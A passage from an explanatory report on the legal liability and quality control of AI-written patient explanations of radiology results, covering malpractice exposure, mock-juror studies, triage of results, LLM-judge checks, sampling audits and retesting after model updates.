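Causation is probably the hardest part of this claim. The patient has to show that a correct explanation would have brought them back for the scan, that the scan would have revealed the cancer, and that earlier treatment would have improved the outcome. Suppose the patient died, and the delay had cut their chance of survival from 80% to 20%. The family could argue that the delay probably caused the death. If the chance fell from 40% to 20%, the patient would probably have died anyway, and the claim would fail under the traditional rule. Some states allow compensation for the lost chance itself.

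The defendants will also point out that the radiologist's report, including the recommendation for a follow-up CT, was in the portal the whole time. The American College of Radiology's handout, *Patient-Friendly AI-Generated Summaries of Radiology Reports*, helps their case because it tells patients that a summary doesn't replace their "responsibility to speak with their provider". In most states, if a jury finds the patient partly at fault, the patient's compensation falls by their share of the blame. A patient who is 20% at fault for a $1 million loss would receive $800,000.

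If the hospital argues that the patient could have read the full report, the patient can reasonably reply that the hospital offered the explanation because many people can't understand the report. The hospital could therefore expect some patients to rely on the explanation alone. The portal's logs may show whether the patient opened the full report, but opening it doesn't prove that they understood it.

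The ordering clinician received the same report and generally has a duty to act on it, whatever the portal told the patient. What the clinician did next could change the case:

- If the clinician did nothing, the patient has an ordinary malpractice claim for failure to follow up, and may hardly need to mention the AI. The hospital and the vendor can argue that the clinician's failure was the real cause. But courts generally don't excuse one careless party because a second party was careless too, if the second failure was foreseeable.
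- If the clinician phoned the patient and booked the scan, but the patient stayed home because the portal had been so reassuring, the clinician has a strong defense. The claim over the explanation is weaker as well, because the patient had heard the correct advice.
- If the clinician read only the AI explanation and skipped the report, the omission misled both of them. The clinician would still struggle to justify not reading the report.

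### The clinicians

A clinician who approves a faulty explanation is an obvious defendant. In Physician's Weekly, a radiologist and malpractice attorney who writes as Dr. MedLaw argues that doctors are fully liable for notes they distribute under their own names, even if AI wrote them. This opinion is about medical notes, but ordinary negligence principles lead to the same result for a message to a patient.

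Breach would be fairly easy to argue. The patient's lawyer can show the jury the radiology report and the AI explanation side by side, and jurors don't need medical training to see that the explanation omits the recommended scan. A radiologist who signed off on the explanation would have recommended that scan only minutes earlier. If the ordering clinician signed off, the patient can complain about both the approval and the missing follow-up.

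A radiologist has the best defense of anyone if the software rewrote their report without involving them. AuntMinnie's *7 malpractice risks in radiology and how to mitigate them* traces suits against radiologists to errors in diagnosis and to failures to communicate findings or recommend further tests. This radiologist found the nodule, reported it and recommended the right test. The patient may still sue the radiologist, especially if the explanation appears under the radiologist's name, and even winning a lawsuit takes time and money. Hospitals that use direct release should therefore keep radiologists' names off explanations the radiologists haven't read.

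Clinicians can also face discipline from the state boards that license them. In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards suggested that boards hold clinicians responsible for AI errors, rather than the companies that make the tools, according to Healthcare Brew (2025). This advice has no direct effect on who pays compensation.

### The hospital

It is settled law that a hospital is liable for the negligence of its employees, so it will usually pay if an employed doctor carelessly approves the nodule explanation. Its liability for doctors who work there as independent contractors is less certain.

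A hospital can also be liable for its own negligence. Courts in many states recognize that hospitals have their own duties, such as choosing staff and equipment with care. Under direct release, this negligence is likely to be the patient's main argument, because the software is not an employee and there is no reviewer who could have made a mistake. The patient would ask whether the hospital tested the tool on its own reports, whether it instructed the model to leave out small nodules, and how it handled complaints. No court seems to have decided how much testing is enough.

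An article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI reports Mello's advice that hospitals start by asking how likely a tool is to be wrong, and how wrong it might be. A hospital that has measured its error rate can show in court that it took care. But if it knows that 9 in 1,000 explanations contain a clinically significant error and keeps releasing them with no way to find the bad ones, a patient's lawyer will use that figure against it. Not measuring is no safer, since a jury could well decide that failing to check breached the hospital's duty of care.

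The hospital's best defense of direct release is that the patient received everything they would have had without the tool, plus an explanation that helps most people. That argument may persuade a jury in general, but it is less convincing when the plaintiff is a patient whom the explanation falsely reassured.

A clinician's sign-off doesn't remove the hospital's own responsibility. If the hospital gives clinicians 15 seconds to review each draft, the patient can argue that it set up a review that was bound to fail.

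### The vendor

A patient could sue the vendor for negligence, or under product liability, the rules that make companies pay for harm from defective products. Both claims face problems that courts haven't resolved. Duquesne University's *The New Malpractice* predicts that courts will be reluctant to apply product liability to AI because software is not a tangible object. Mello writes that patients may also struggle to show that a safer design was available, or that a defect in an opaque model caused the wrong output.

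A patient who sues the vendor may find it easier to show an error and a safer design for an AI explanation than for other medical AI. If the radiologist recommended a scan and the AI left it out, anyone can see the omission by comparing the explanation with the radiologist's report, even if nobody can say why the model left it out. The patient can also easily describe a safer design, in which the software copies the radiologist's recommendation into a fixed line. The patient would still have to convince the court that the vendor should have built it that way.

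Whether the vendor owes the patient any duty may depend on whether a clinician reviews the explanation before release. Mello lists as an open question whether developers have a duty to patients when a human makes the final decision. If a clinician must sign off, the vendor can argue that it supplied a draft to a professional who was supposed to check it, which it can't argue under direct release.

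An Alabama case shows how a contract can protect a developer from liability. According to Justia, a family medicine clinic in Albertville licensed a heart disease screening program from HeartWise. A patient's family later brought a wrongful death claim. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer avoided liability because its license left final medical decisions to the doctors. According to FindLaw, the state's supreme court upheld part of the lower court's judgment, reversed part and sent the case back. Because this is one state's decision about a screening program, it is a weak basis for predicting cases about language models.

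Experts disagree about where the law is heading. Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms and society at the University of California, Davis, told Axios that U.S. courts are holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall who specializes in malpractice litigation, says in AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) that software companies typically face little liability and may get better at protecting themselves from it. Hilbert was talking about AI in general, so Sheppard's view is probably the better guide to medical cases for now.

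The table applies these principles to the nodule case. The entries are interpretations, since no court has ruled on any of the four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Clinicians | Hospital | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off by the radiologist | The radiologist for approving the text, and the ordering clinician for any failure to follow up | For its employees, and for how it organized the review | Can blame the reviewer |
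| Sign-off by the ordering clinician | The ordering clinician for both | The same | Can blame the reviewer |
| Automatic attachment | The ordering clinician for any failure to follow up | Also for choosing, testing and monitoring the tool | Has no reviewer to blame, but may deny that software is a product |
| On-demand explanation | The same as for automatic attachment | The same, with more dispute about what the patient asked | The same |

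If the patient used a laboratory's own assistant, such as Quest's, the laboratory replaces the hospital in the last row. The ordering clinician still has to follow up.

### Why sign-off concentrates blame

People tend to blame the person who seems to be in control, and a clinician's signature on an explanation makes that control easy to prove. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who found that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because of this tendency. They noted that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

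A clinician who signs off on many drafts will approve some faulty ones. A clinician who reviews 20 explanations a day, 225 days a year, reviews 4,500 a year. At the pooled rate of 0.9%, about 40 of those would contain a clinically significant error. If the clinician caught half, they would approve the other 20 or so. Most would harm nobody, and Mello points out that few negligent injuries lead to a claim. Under direct release, all 40 would reach patients, but the clinician would have approved none.

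Sign-off can therefore reduce the number of injured patients and still increase the risk to individual clinicians. For a hospital that employs its doctors, the difference in cost may be modest, because it pays in either case. The difference matters more to the doctors, because an insurer that settles a malpractice claim on behalf of a named clinician must report the payment to a national database that hospitals check when they appoint staff.

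*AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) summarizes an issue brief in which the American Medical Association (AMA) set out separate responsibilities for physicians, developers and health care organizations. In November 2026, the AMA also called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. If a hospital or insurer requires physicians to use a product, the AMA wants that organization to be responsible for the resulting errors.

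Even if legislators adopted these proposals, a reviewer who approved the nodule explanation without reading it might get no protection, because reading the draft is part of a drafting tool's intended use. The proposals would give more protection to a doctor whose hospital requires them to review hundreds of drafts.

### What mock jurors decided

Jury experiments give some idea of how AI affects blame. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge two invented lawsuits against a radiologist. In one, the radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and in the other, a lung cancer in a patient who died. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that the team randomly assigned participants to five versions of the facts. One version left out AI, and the others varied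 what the AI had found and whether participants learned its error rates.

| What participants read about the brain bleed | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About a third |
| The AI found the bleed, and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% |

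In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Telling participants the AI's error rate made them more lenient toward radiologists who disagreed with it.

A second experiment, published in Nature Health in March 2026, tested whether the radiologist's way of working matters. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who reported no bleeding on a brain scan that an AI system had correctly flagged. The patient then received a blood thinner and suffered permanent brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it.

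Participants sided with the patient more often when the radiologist had read the scan only once. The abstract of the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when there was one reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when there were two. With samples of this size, the true difference could be anywhere from about 11 to 33 percentage points. One sentence in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reverses the result, but the article's figures match the abstract. *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, from Penn State, the university of one of the researchers, also reports that two readings lowered perceived liability.

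These results apply only partly to AI explanations. In the experiments, the AI gave a second opinion on an image, and the radiologist made a difficult judgment. In the nodule case, the radiologist read the image correctly, and the mistake was in a text that a reviewer could have checked against the report. The closest match is the version in which the AI and the radiologist both missed the bleed. Participants judged that radiologist no more harshly than one who worked without AI. Real jurors may be less forgiving of a reviewer who missed an incorrect sentence than of a radiologist who missed a faint bleed.

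The experiments also had only one defendant, so the results don't show how a jury would divide responsibility between that defendant and a hospital or vendor. The injured patients in the experiments had no chance to protect themselves, whereas the nodule patient had the correct report in the portal. And participants in an online study decide without hearing lawyers argue or discussing the case with other jurors.

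The finding about disagreement may become more relevant if hospitals add software that flags omissions in drafts. If the software flags the missing scan and the reviewer dismisses the flag, the case resembles the version of the study in which nearly three quarters sided against the radiologist. The record system will also have logged the dismissal. Flagging tools probably still reduce liability overall if they prevent enough errors, but hospitals can expect ignored flags to come up in court.

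Reading the report before the AI draft may give reviewers some legal protection, much as the first unaided reading did in the second experiment. They could note the main finding and the recommended follow-up before opening the draft. Nobody seems to have tested this with jurors, and the extra step would take time. In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein describes the same trade-off for scans, saying that a second reading takes longer but lowers the legal risk.

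Older research found a similar penalty for rejecting AI advice about treatment. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI recommendation and the patient came to harm. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) sum up the American experiments in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, writing that jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable who reject the AI's advice. The comparable case in sign-off is a reviewer who deletes a correct warning from the draft, which will be easy to find if the hospital keeps both versions.

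### Claims so far

There is no publicly known lawsuit over a hospital's AI explanation of a test result. Claims over medical software of any kind are rare. Stanford HAI (2024) reports an analysis of 51 cases in which AI or other software allegedly caused physical injury. These cases generally involved software for managing care or resources, doctors' use of software in treatment decisions, or faulty programs inside medical devices.

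The closest claim concerns a general chatbot. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in California in July 2026, accusing the company of practicing medicine without a license and failing to protect people who ask for health advice. He alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. A ruling could help settle whether an AI company owes a duty to people who rely on its answers. It would be less relevant to hospitals, because no clinician approved ChatGPT's text and no official report accompanied it.

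The absence of cases is weak evidence that the legal risk is low. Most malpractice claims settle privately, those that reach court take years, and AI assistants that release explanations without clinician review are still new.

Insurers expect courts to start from the existing rules. *Will Courts Hold Physicians Accountable for AI Decisions?*, from the large malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, says early cases rely on traditional malpractice principles. The insurer's chief executive, Richard Anderson, says in Medical Economics' *'An unstable situation'* (2026) that the legal system has established ways to sue doctors and hospitals but almost no precedent for holding AI accountable.

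### Insurance and contract terms

Before a hospital starts direct release, it should ask its malpractice insurer in writing whether the policy covers a text that no clinician wrote or read, because a policy for professional services might not clearly include one. In *When the Patient Gets the Preview*, an article for an association of malpractice insurers, Boerger suggests that underwriters look at how a hospital releases results, escalates abnormal ones and covers messages after hours. Boerger also notes that errors by public AI tools that patients use on their own don't create liability for these insurers. A hospital can't assume the same for a tool it puts in its own portal.

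The contract with the vendor determines who ultimately pays. Mello recommends bargaining for an indemnity, which is the vendor's promise to cover the hospital's losses, and for proof that the vendor has enough insurance to do so. Suppose the nodule patient wins $1 million from the hospital. With a full indemnity, the vendor repays all of it. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at its yearly fee of $200,000, the hospital loses $800,000. The contract should also specify whether the indemnity still applies if the hospital edits the prompt or switches from reviewing drafts to releasing them automatically.

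Mello also advises hospitals to negotiate away disclaimers in the vendor's terms of use. The liability terms that hospitals have agreed with Epic and Oracle for their assistants don't appear to be public, so a hospital can't easily compare its offer with other hospitals' terms. It may have some bargaining power, though. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, describing a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over responsibility for AI agents. Anderson says that health care providers are still the liable party in most states, but he sees a sign of change in Doctronic, a company that has bought malpractice insurance for its AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah.

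Warnings to patients give limited protection. A notice that AI can make mistakes supports the argument that the patient should have read the report or called the doctor. But the notice isn't an agreement not to sue, and US courts have often refused to enforce such agreements for medical care.

A hospital also needs records to defend itself. It should already be storing the drafts, final texts and model versions, and Mello recommends also keeping the reasons for accepting or rejecting the tool's suggestions. In the nodule case, it would also matter when the reviewer and the patient opened each text. Records of on-demand chats need the same care. Sutter keeps Emmie chats out of the legal medical record, but if the hospital or Epic stores them, a court may still order their release. If nobody stores them, the patient's screenshot may be the only evidence of what the explanation said.

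## Sorting results between the two and checking quality over time

A hospital can release explanations of routine results directly and have clinicians sign off on the rest. In the example below, this saves about 60% of the review time and keeps a clinician involved when the news is bad. The main risk is that the software misclassifies a serious report as routine, so no clinician reviews its explanation. A second language model can compare each explanation with its report and hold back mismatches, but it also flags many correct explanations and may miss the same errors as the first model. The hospital therefore also needs people to check a random sample of explanations.

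### A possible sorting rule

The rule in the table is an illustration and doesn't come from any hospital's actual policy.

| The report describes | What the patient gets |
|---|---|
| A normal result, or one that hasn't changed since an earlier test | An AI explanation by direct release |
| A new or suspected cancer, a pregnancy loss or an urgent finding | A call from a clinician if possible, then an explanation after sign-off |
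| A finding with a recommended follow-up | An explanation after sign-off |
| Something ambiguous | The report and a way to reach a clinician, but no AI explanation |

The invented nodule report would go to a clinician because it recommends another scan. The word "indeterminate" doesn't make it ambiguous, since the radiologist states clearly that the scan can't settle the question. A report is ambiguous if a careful reader could take it two ways, for example if it puts the nodule in the right lung in one paragraph and the left lung in another. A model would have to guess which side is correct, and the radiologist needs to fix the report anyway.

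Even routine results need care. "Stable" may describe a cancer that treatment is controlling, so a hospital might directly release explanations of stable findings only when the findings were harmless to begin with. A normal scan also doesn't prove that a patient in pain is healthy, and the explanation shouldn't imply that it does.

If a hospital releases explanations of normal results instantly but holds the others for clinician sign-off, patients will learn that a missing explanation means bad news. The hospital could make this less obvious by also sending a random tenth of normal results for sign-off. It could then compare errors and follow-up calls fairly, because similar results would be handled under both policies.

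### Who does the sorting

The simplest method is to sort results by type of test. A hospital can send every early-pregnancy ultrasound to a clinician, so it doesn't have to depend on software to recognize a pregnancy loss. Some reports also contain a standard code that software can read reliably, such as the BI-RADS category that radiologists assign to mammograms.

For other reports, the radiologist could tick a box marked "routine" when signing. If that takes two seconds, 100,000 reports a year would take about 56 hours. A language model can sort free text without that work, and hospitals already use software for something similar. Epic reported in December 2026 that Emory Healthcare's lung nodule program uses Epic's AI to find mentions of incidental nodules in radiologists' notes. In less than a year, it helped 44 patients get a cancer diagnosis earlier than they probably would have otherwise.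 That figure doesn't show how many nodules the software missed.

Sorting should be based on the report rather than the AI explanation. The faulty nodule explanation omits the follow-up scan, so a sorter that read only the explanation could mistake the result for a routine one and release it without clinician review.

### When the sorting goes wrong

Suppose that of 100,000 reports, 60,000 are routine, 35,000 need a clinician and 5,000 are ambiguous. Suppose also that the sorter wrongly labels 2% of the reports that need a clinician as routine, and sends 10% of the routine ones to clinicians.

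Clinicians would then review 40,300 explanations. At a minute each, that takes about 670 hours, compared with 1,667 hours for all 100,000. The 6,000 unnecessary reviews take 100 of the 670 hours and do little harm beyond the delay.

The other, more serious mistake would give 700 patients a directly released explanation of a result that should have gone to a clinician. Between 6 and 28 of these explanations would be seriously wrong at the error rates found in earlier studies, which range from 0.9% for reports in general to 4% for severe errors in cancer reports. The rest would be accurate, but some patients would learn from a screen that they have cancer, with nobody to talk to.

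The sorter should therefore send doubtful cases to a clinician. If a hospital uses several methods, it can require all of them to agree before it releases an explanation directly. It should also have someone read a sample of the reports behind directly released explanations to check that they were routine. In this example, a sample of 300 would include about four that should have gone to a clinician.

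### Checking explanations with a second model

Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, had GPT-5 act as a judge of other models' explanations. It worked in two steps, to which a hospital would add a third:

1. The judge lists each finding in the report with its condition, location, severity and degree of certainty.
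2. It compares the list with the explanation and looks for findings that are altered, missing or unsupported.
3. The hospital's software releases the explanation if it passes. If it fails, the software sends it to a clinician or gives the patient only the report.

The list in the first step has no entry for recommended follow-up, so the faulty nodule explanation might pass. A hospital that uses this method should add that entry.

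The best performance figures come from Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*. Twelve physicians graded 840 AI-written medical texts, including 190 plain-language versions of radiology findings, on a scale that also works as a sorting rule:

- Level 1, no risk: an expert need not review the text.
- Level 2, low risk: review is optional.
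- Level 3, moderate risk: an expert must review it.
- Level 4, high risk: an expert must rewrite it.

GPT-4o, used as a judge without extra training, flagged 83.5% of the texts physicians had rated level 3 or 4 and correctly passed 86.1% of the others. With extra training, it caught fewer unsafe texts but also held back fewer safe ones. The table applies these rates to 100,000 explanations, of which 900 contain a clinically significant error.

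| Judge | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct explanations held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 750 | 150 | 13,800 |
| GPT-4o with extra training | 710 | 190 | 9,300 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini combined, both with extra training | 790 | 110 | 18,300 |

With GPT-4o as the only judge, only about 1 in 19 of the explanations it held back would contain a significant error. Reviewing all of these roughly 14,500 explanations would take about 240 hours at a minute each, far less than reviewing everything. On these figures, GPT-4o would also miss fewer errors than clinicians who catch half of them.

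The figures are probably too optimistic for everyday use. Aali and colleagues had a model put errors into most of the texts, and nearly half of the errors physicians found were invented claims. Only 14% were omissions, which are harder for models to detect. If a judge caught just 30% of the errors in real explanations, close to the rate Fox and colleagues measured for omissions in clinical notes, it would miss 630 of the 900.

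Accuracy also depends on the language. When GPT-4o had to choose among all four levels, it scored 0.59 out of 1 on simplified English radiology findings but 0.44 on Spanish translations of hospital notes. Language may not explain the whole gap, because these are different kinds of text. Still, a hospital shouldn't assume that a judge it has tested in English works as well in Spanish. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that judges often agreed moderately or strongly with experts, but that reliability varied widely between tasks.

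Experts don't always agree with each other. Paschali and colleagues found that GPT-5's agreement with two radiologists was 0.55 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the radiologists' agreement with each other was 0.53. A vendor could truthfully advertise that such a judge is as good as a radiologist, but the low scores mainly show how hard it is to agree on what counts as an error.

Some false alarms come from badly chosen instructions. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), a judge scored some summaries low for completeness mainly because they didn't repeat the patient's name after the first sentence. The summaries had seemed to be missing important clinical information until the researchers read them. A hospital can fix this kind of problem only if someone reads what the judge holds back.

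### What the judge should look for

Paschali and colleagues also tested which details get lost. They changed words in radiology reports, such as "mild" to "severe", and checked whether the explanations changed too. The best of six models, GPT-5-mini, missed 8.1% of changes to disease names, but 23.7% of changes to anatomy, 22.3% of changes to the degree of certainty and 21.2% of changes to descriptive words. It missed 24 of 46 changes involving the word "suspicious".

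The true rates may be somewhat lower, because the researchers counted misses by matching words in the judge's list of changes. An explanation that correctly turned "suspicious" into "worrying" could have counted as a miss. But radiologists often use "suspicious" to raise the possibility of cancer, so the word deserves its own check. Paschali and colleagues suggest simple rules of this kind, which would send an explanation to a person if it dropped a word for severity or body region.

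The researchers sorted 100 unsupported additions by hand. Of these, 45 were follow-up recommendations that the report didn't contain, and none involved invented anatomy. A judge should therefore check for recommendations, such as scans, that the model made up as well as ones it left out.

### Why two models can miss the same error

If a judge misses 20% of errors, a second judge that also misses 20% might seem to reduce the total to 4%. That is true only if the two make their mistakes independently. If each judge misses a share *p* of errors, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, then:

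share that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between the mistakes of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three judges from different companies. It averaged 0.56 on a general test of which of two answers is better. At that correlation, two judges that each miss 20% of errors would both miss the same 13%. Out of 900 errors, both would miss about 117, compared with 36 if their misses were independent.

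In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when the models came from different companies. The questions weren't medical, so the figure for explanations of test results could be different.

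Different models can make the same mistakes, probably because they learn from much of the same text and go through similar training. This can happen with the model that writes the explanation and the one that checks it. If both treat follow-up of small nodules as a minor detail, the checker will approve explanations that leave it out, though it is there to catch such omissions. A hospital can also cause this problem by telling both models to ignore minor findings.

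Using a judge from another company may help a little. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. Having several judges discuss a text may not help. In Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, a single judge agreed with physicians better than a group did, partly because discussion led the group's members to give high scores.

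A second check works better if it doesn't use a language model. Ordinary software can compare the measurements, the words "left" and "right", and the follow-up interval in the two texts. It will miss anything phrased unexpectedly, but there is no reason to expect it to overlook the same things as a model.

### The Wisconsin grading tool

In November and December 2026, UW Health and Epic announced a free tool for grading "AI-written patient summaries". The tool grades summaries that AI writes for clinicians, not explanations that it writes for patients. According to UW Health's *UW researchers build AI ‘judge’ to grade AI-written patient summaries* (2026), the summaries condense a patient's medical record so that a clinician can catch up before a visit.

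The tool consists of a nine-item scorecard, PDSQI-9, and a language model that applies it. The items include whether a summary is accurate, thorough, well organized and useful to the clinician. The model flags weak summaries but doesn't correct them. UW Health uses the tool to monitor its own summaries and AI-drafted clinic notes, and any health system can download it from Epic's open-source repository.

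Croxford and colleagues tested the approach on 40 summaries. The best model's scores agreed with those of seven physicians at 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each grading took the model 22 seconds and cost 5 cents, while a physician took about 10 minutes. The agreement figure compares the median score from seven runs of the model with the median from the seven physicians, so a single run may be less reliable. It also measures agreement on overall quality, not whether the model catches rare dangerous errors.

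A hospital shouldn't use the scorecard unchanged for AI explanations. A summary full of medical terms could score well because clinicians understand it, and no item measures whether a patient would know what to do next. The items on accuracy and thoroughness could be a starting point, but the hospital would have to test the adapted version against its own clinicians' ratings.

The cost is encouraging, though. Grading 100,000 explanations a year at 5 cents each would cost $5,000, and explanations of radiology reports might cost less to grade because the reports are much shorter than the records in this study.

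### How a sampling audit works

In a sampling audit, a clinician who doesn't know what the judge decided compares a random sample of released explanations with the test reports they explain. A second clinician confirms any significant error, and the hospital then corrects the explanation and contacts the patient.

The number of errors in a sample depends partly on luck. If the true rate is 0.9%, a sample of 300 contains 2.7 significant errors on average. The chance that it contains none is:

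(1 − 0.009)³⁰⁰ = 0.066, or about 7%

An audit that finds no errors in a sample of 300 shows only that the error rate is probably below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce a clean sample about 5% of the time. A hospital with 900 significant errors a year could therefore run a proper audit and find none. To rule out lower rates with the same confidence, the hospital needs larger samples.

| Rate to rule out | Explanations to check, all without a significant error |
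|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures assume that the auditors notice every error. If they notice only half, as clinicians did with omissions in an earlier study, they will find no errors in a sample of 300 about 26% of the time, and finding none shows only that the error rate is probably below 2%. Auditors should therefore work more slowly than reviewers do in daily practice. Auditing 300 explanations at five minutes each takes 25 hours.

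An overall sample also reveals little about small groups. If 5% of explanations are in Spanish, a sample of 300 will include about 15 of them. Finding no errors in those 15 rules out only error rates above 18%. A hospital should draw separate samples for each major language, and separate samples for explanations released directly and those a clinician signed off on.

### What to track

An audit finds errors in the text, but not what patients do after reading it. The hospital also needs to track several other things.

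- Complaints: These are cheap to collect but seldom reveal omissions. The American College of Radiology's handout, *Patient-Friendly AI-Generated Summaries of Radiology Reports*, tells patients to take confusing or worrying summaries to their provider or radiologist. Complaints will therefore arrive at many different offices, and staff need a shared place to record them.
- Calls and messages: More calls may mean that the explanations are confusing. Fewer calls may mean that they are clear or that they are falsely reassuring.
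- Missed follow-up: The hospital can take all reports that recommend another test and count how many patients have it on time. For the nodule patient, the answer would take up to a year, so the hospital should also count how many have an appointment within 30 days.
- Differences by language: The hospital should compare all of these figures, and the share of explanations that the judge holds back, between languages.

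A hospital could borrow from the *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* that the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, wrote for AI-generated discharge summaries. The framework has entries for how often to monitor each measure, who is responsible and whom to notify. Without a named person, a rise in missed scans may go unnoticed even if it appears on a dashboard.

A hospital should also be suspicious of improving scores. In teaching slides for clinicians, Liao and Chen (2026) list "metric gaming" among the common pitfalls of automated evaluation. If staff keep adjusting the prompt until the judge approves more explanations, they may only be fitting the prompt to the judge. The human audit is the best way to find out whether the explanations have improved.

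### When to stop

A hospital should decide before launch what would make it suspend direct release, because agreeing on a limit is harder once the tool is popular. The triggers below are examples.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| An explanation contributes to serious harm | Suspend direct release for that type of report and investigate |
| The same significant error appears in several patients' explanations | Suspend direct release for that type of report and search for other cases |
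| The assistant explains a result that the portal is still hiding | Switch it off everywhere |
| Six or more significant errors in an audit of 300 | Return to sign-off until a larger audit is complete |
| The judge or the sorter stops working | Hold all new explanations |

The limit of six is a compromise, because a lower limit would catch a doubling of the error rate sooner but cause more unnecessary halts. An audit will reach six by chance about 6% of the time if the true rate stays at 0.9%, and only about 45% of the time if the rate doubles to 1.8%. Combining the results of several months makes a doubling easier to detect.

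Stopping direct release unnecessarily does fairly little harm, since patients can still read the original report. Someone on duty should therefore be able to stop it at night or on a weekend without waiting for a committee.

### Why a model update calls for retesting

A new model may make fewer errors on average but still make errors the old one didn't. It may also respond differently to the hospital's prompt, so a hospital can't assume that a prompt refined for one model will suit the next. In tests by Paschali and colleagues, explanations by Claude Sonnet 4.5 were more faithful with a detailed prompt than with a one-sentence prompt (76% compared with 70%). For MedGemma, a medical model from Google, the detailed prompt gave a slightly lower score (67% compared with 71%), although that difference could be due to chance.

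The judge needs retesting too, even if only the writing model has changed, because a judge that catches the old model's typical errors may miss the new one's. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating error rates for each pair of model and judge against answers that people have verified.

The hospital can keep a fixed set of past reports and run both versions on it. Difficult reports make the best test because severe errors are more common in them. At a severe error rate of 4%, 300 cancer reports would produce about 12 severe errors, and a doubling to 24 would be hard to miss. In 300 ordinary reports, a doubling would raise the count from about three to five, which could easily be chance.

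The hospital can also alter some of the reports, as Paschali and colleagues did using a list of 247 terms, which they published with their code. In the nodule report, for example, it could change "right" to "left" or "indeterminate" to "suspicious" and check that the explanation changes too. Software can do most of this overnight.

The same tests make sense whenever the prompt or the radiologists' report template changes. For on-demand assistants, the contract should require advance notice of model updates and let the hospital keep the old version until the new one has passed these tests.
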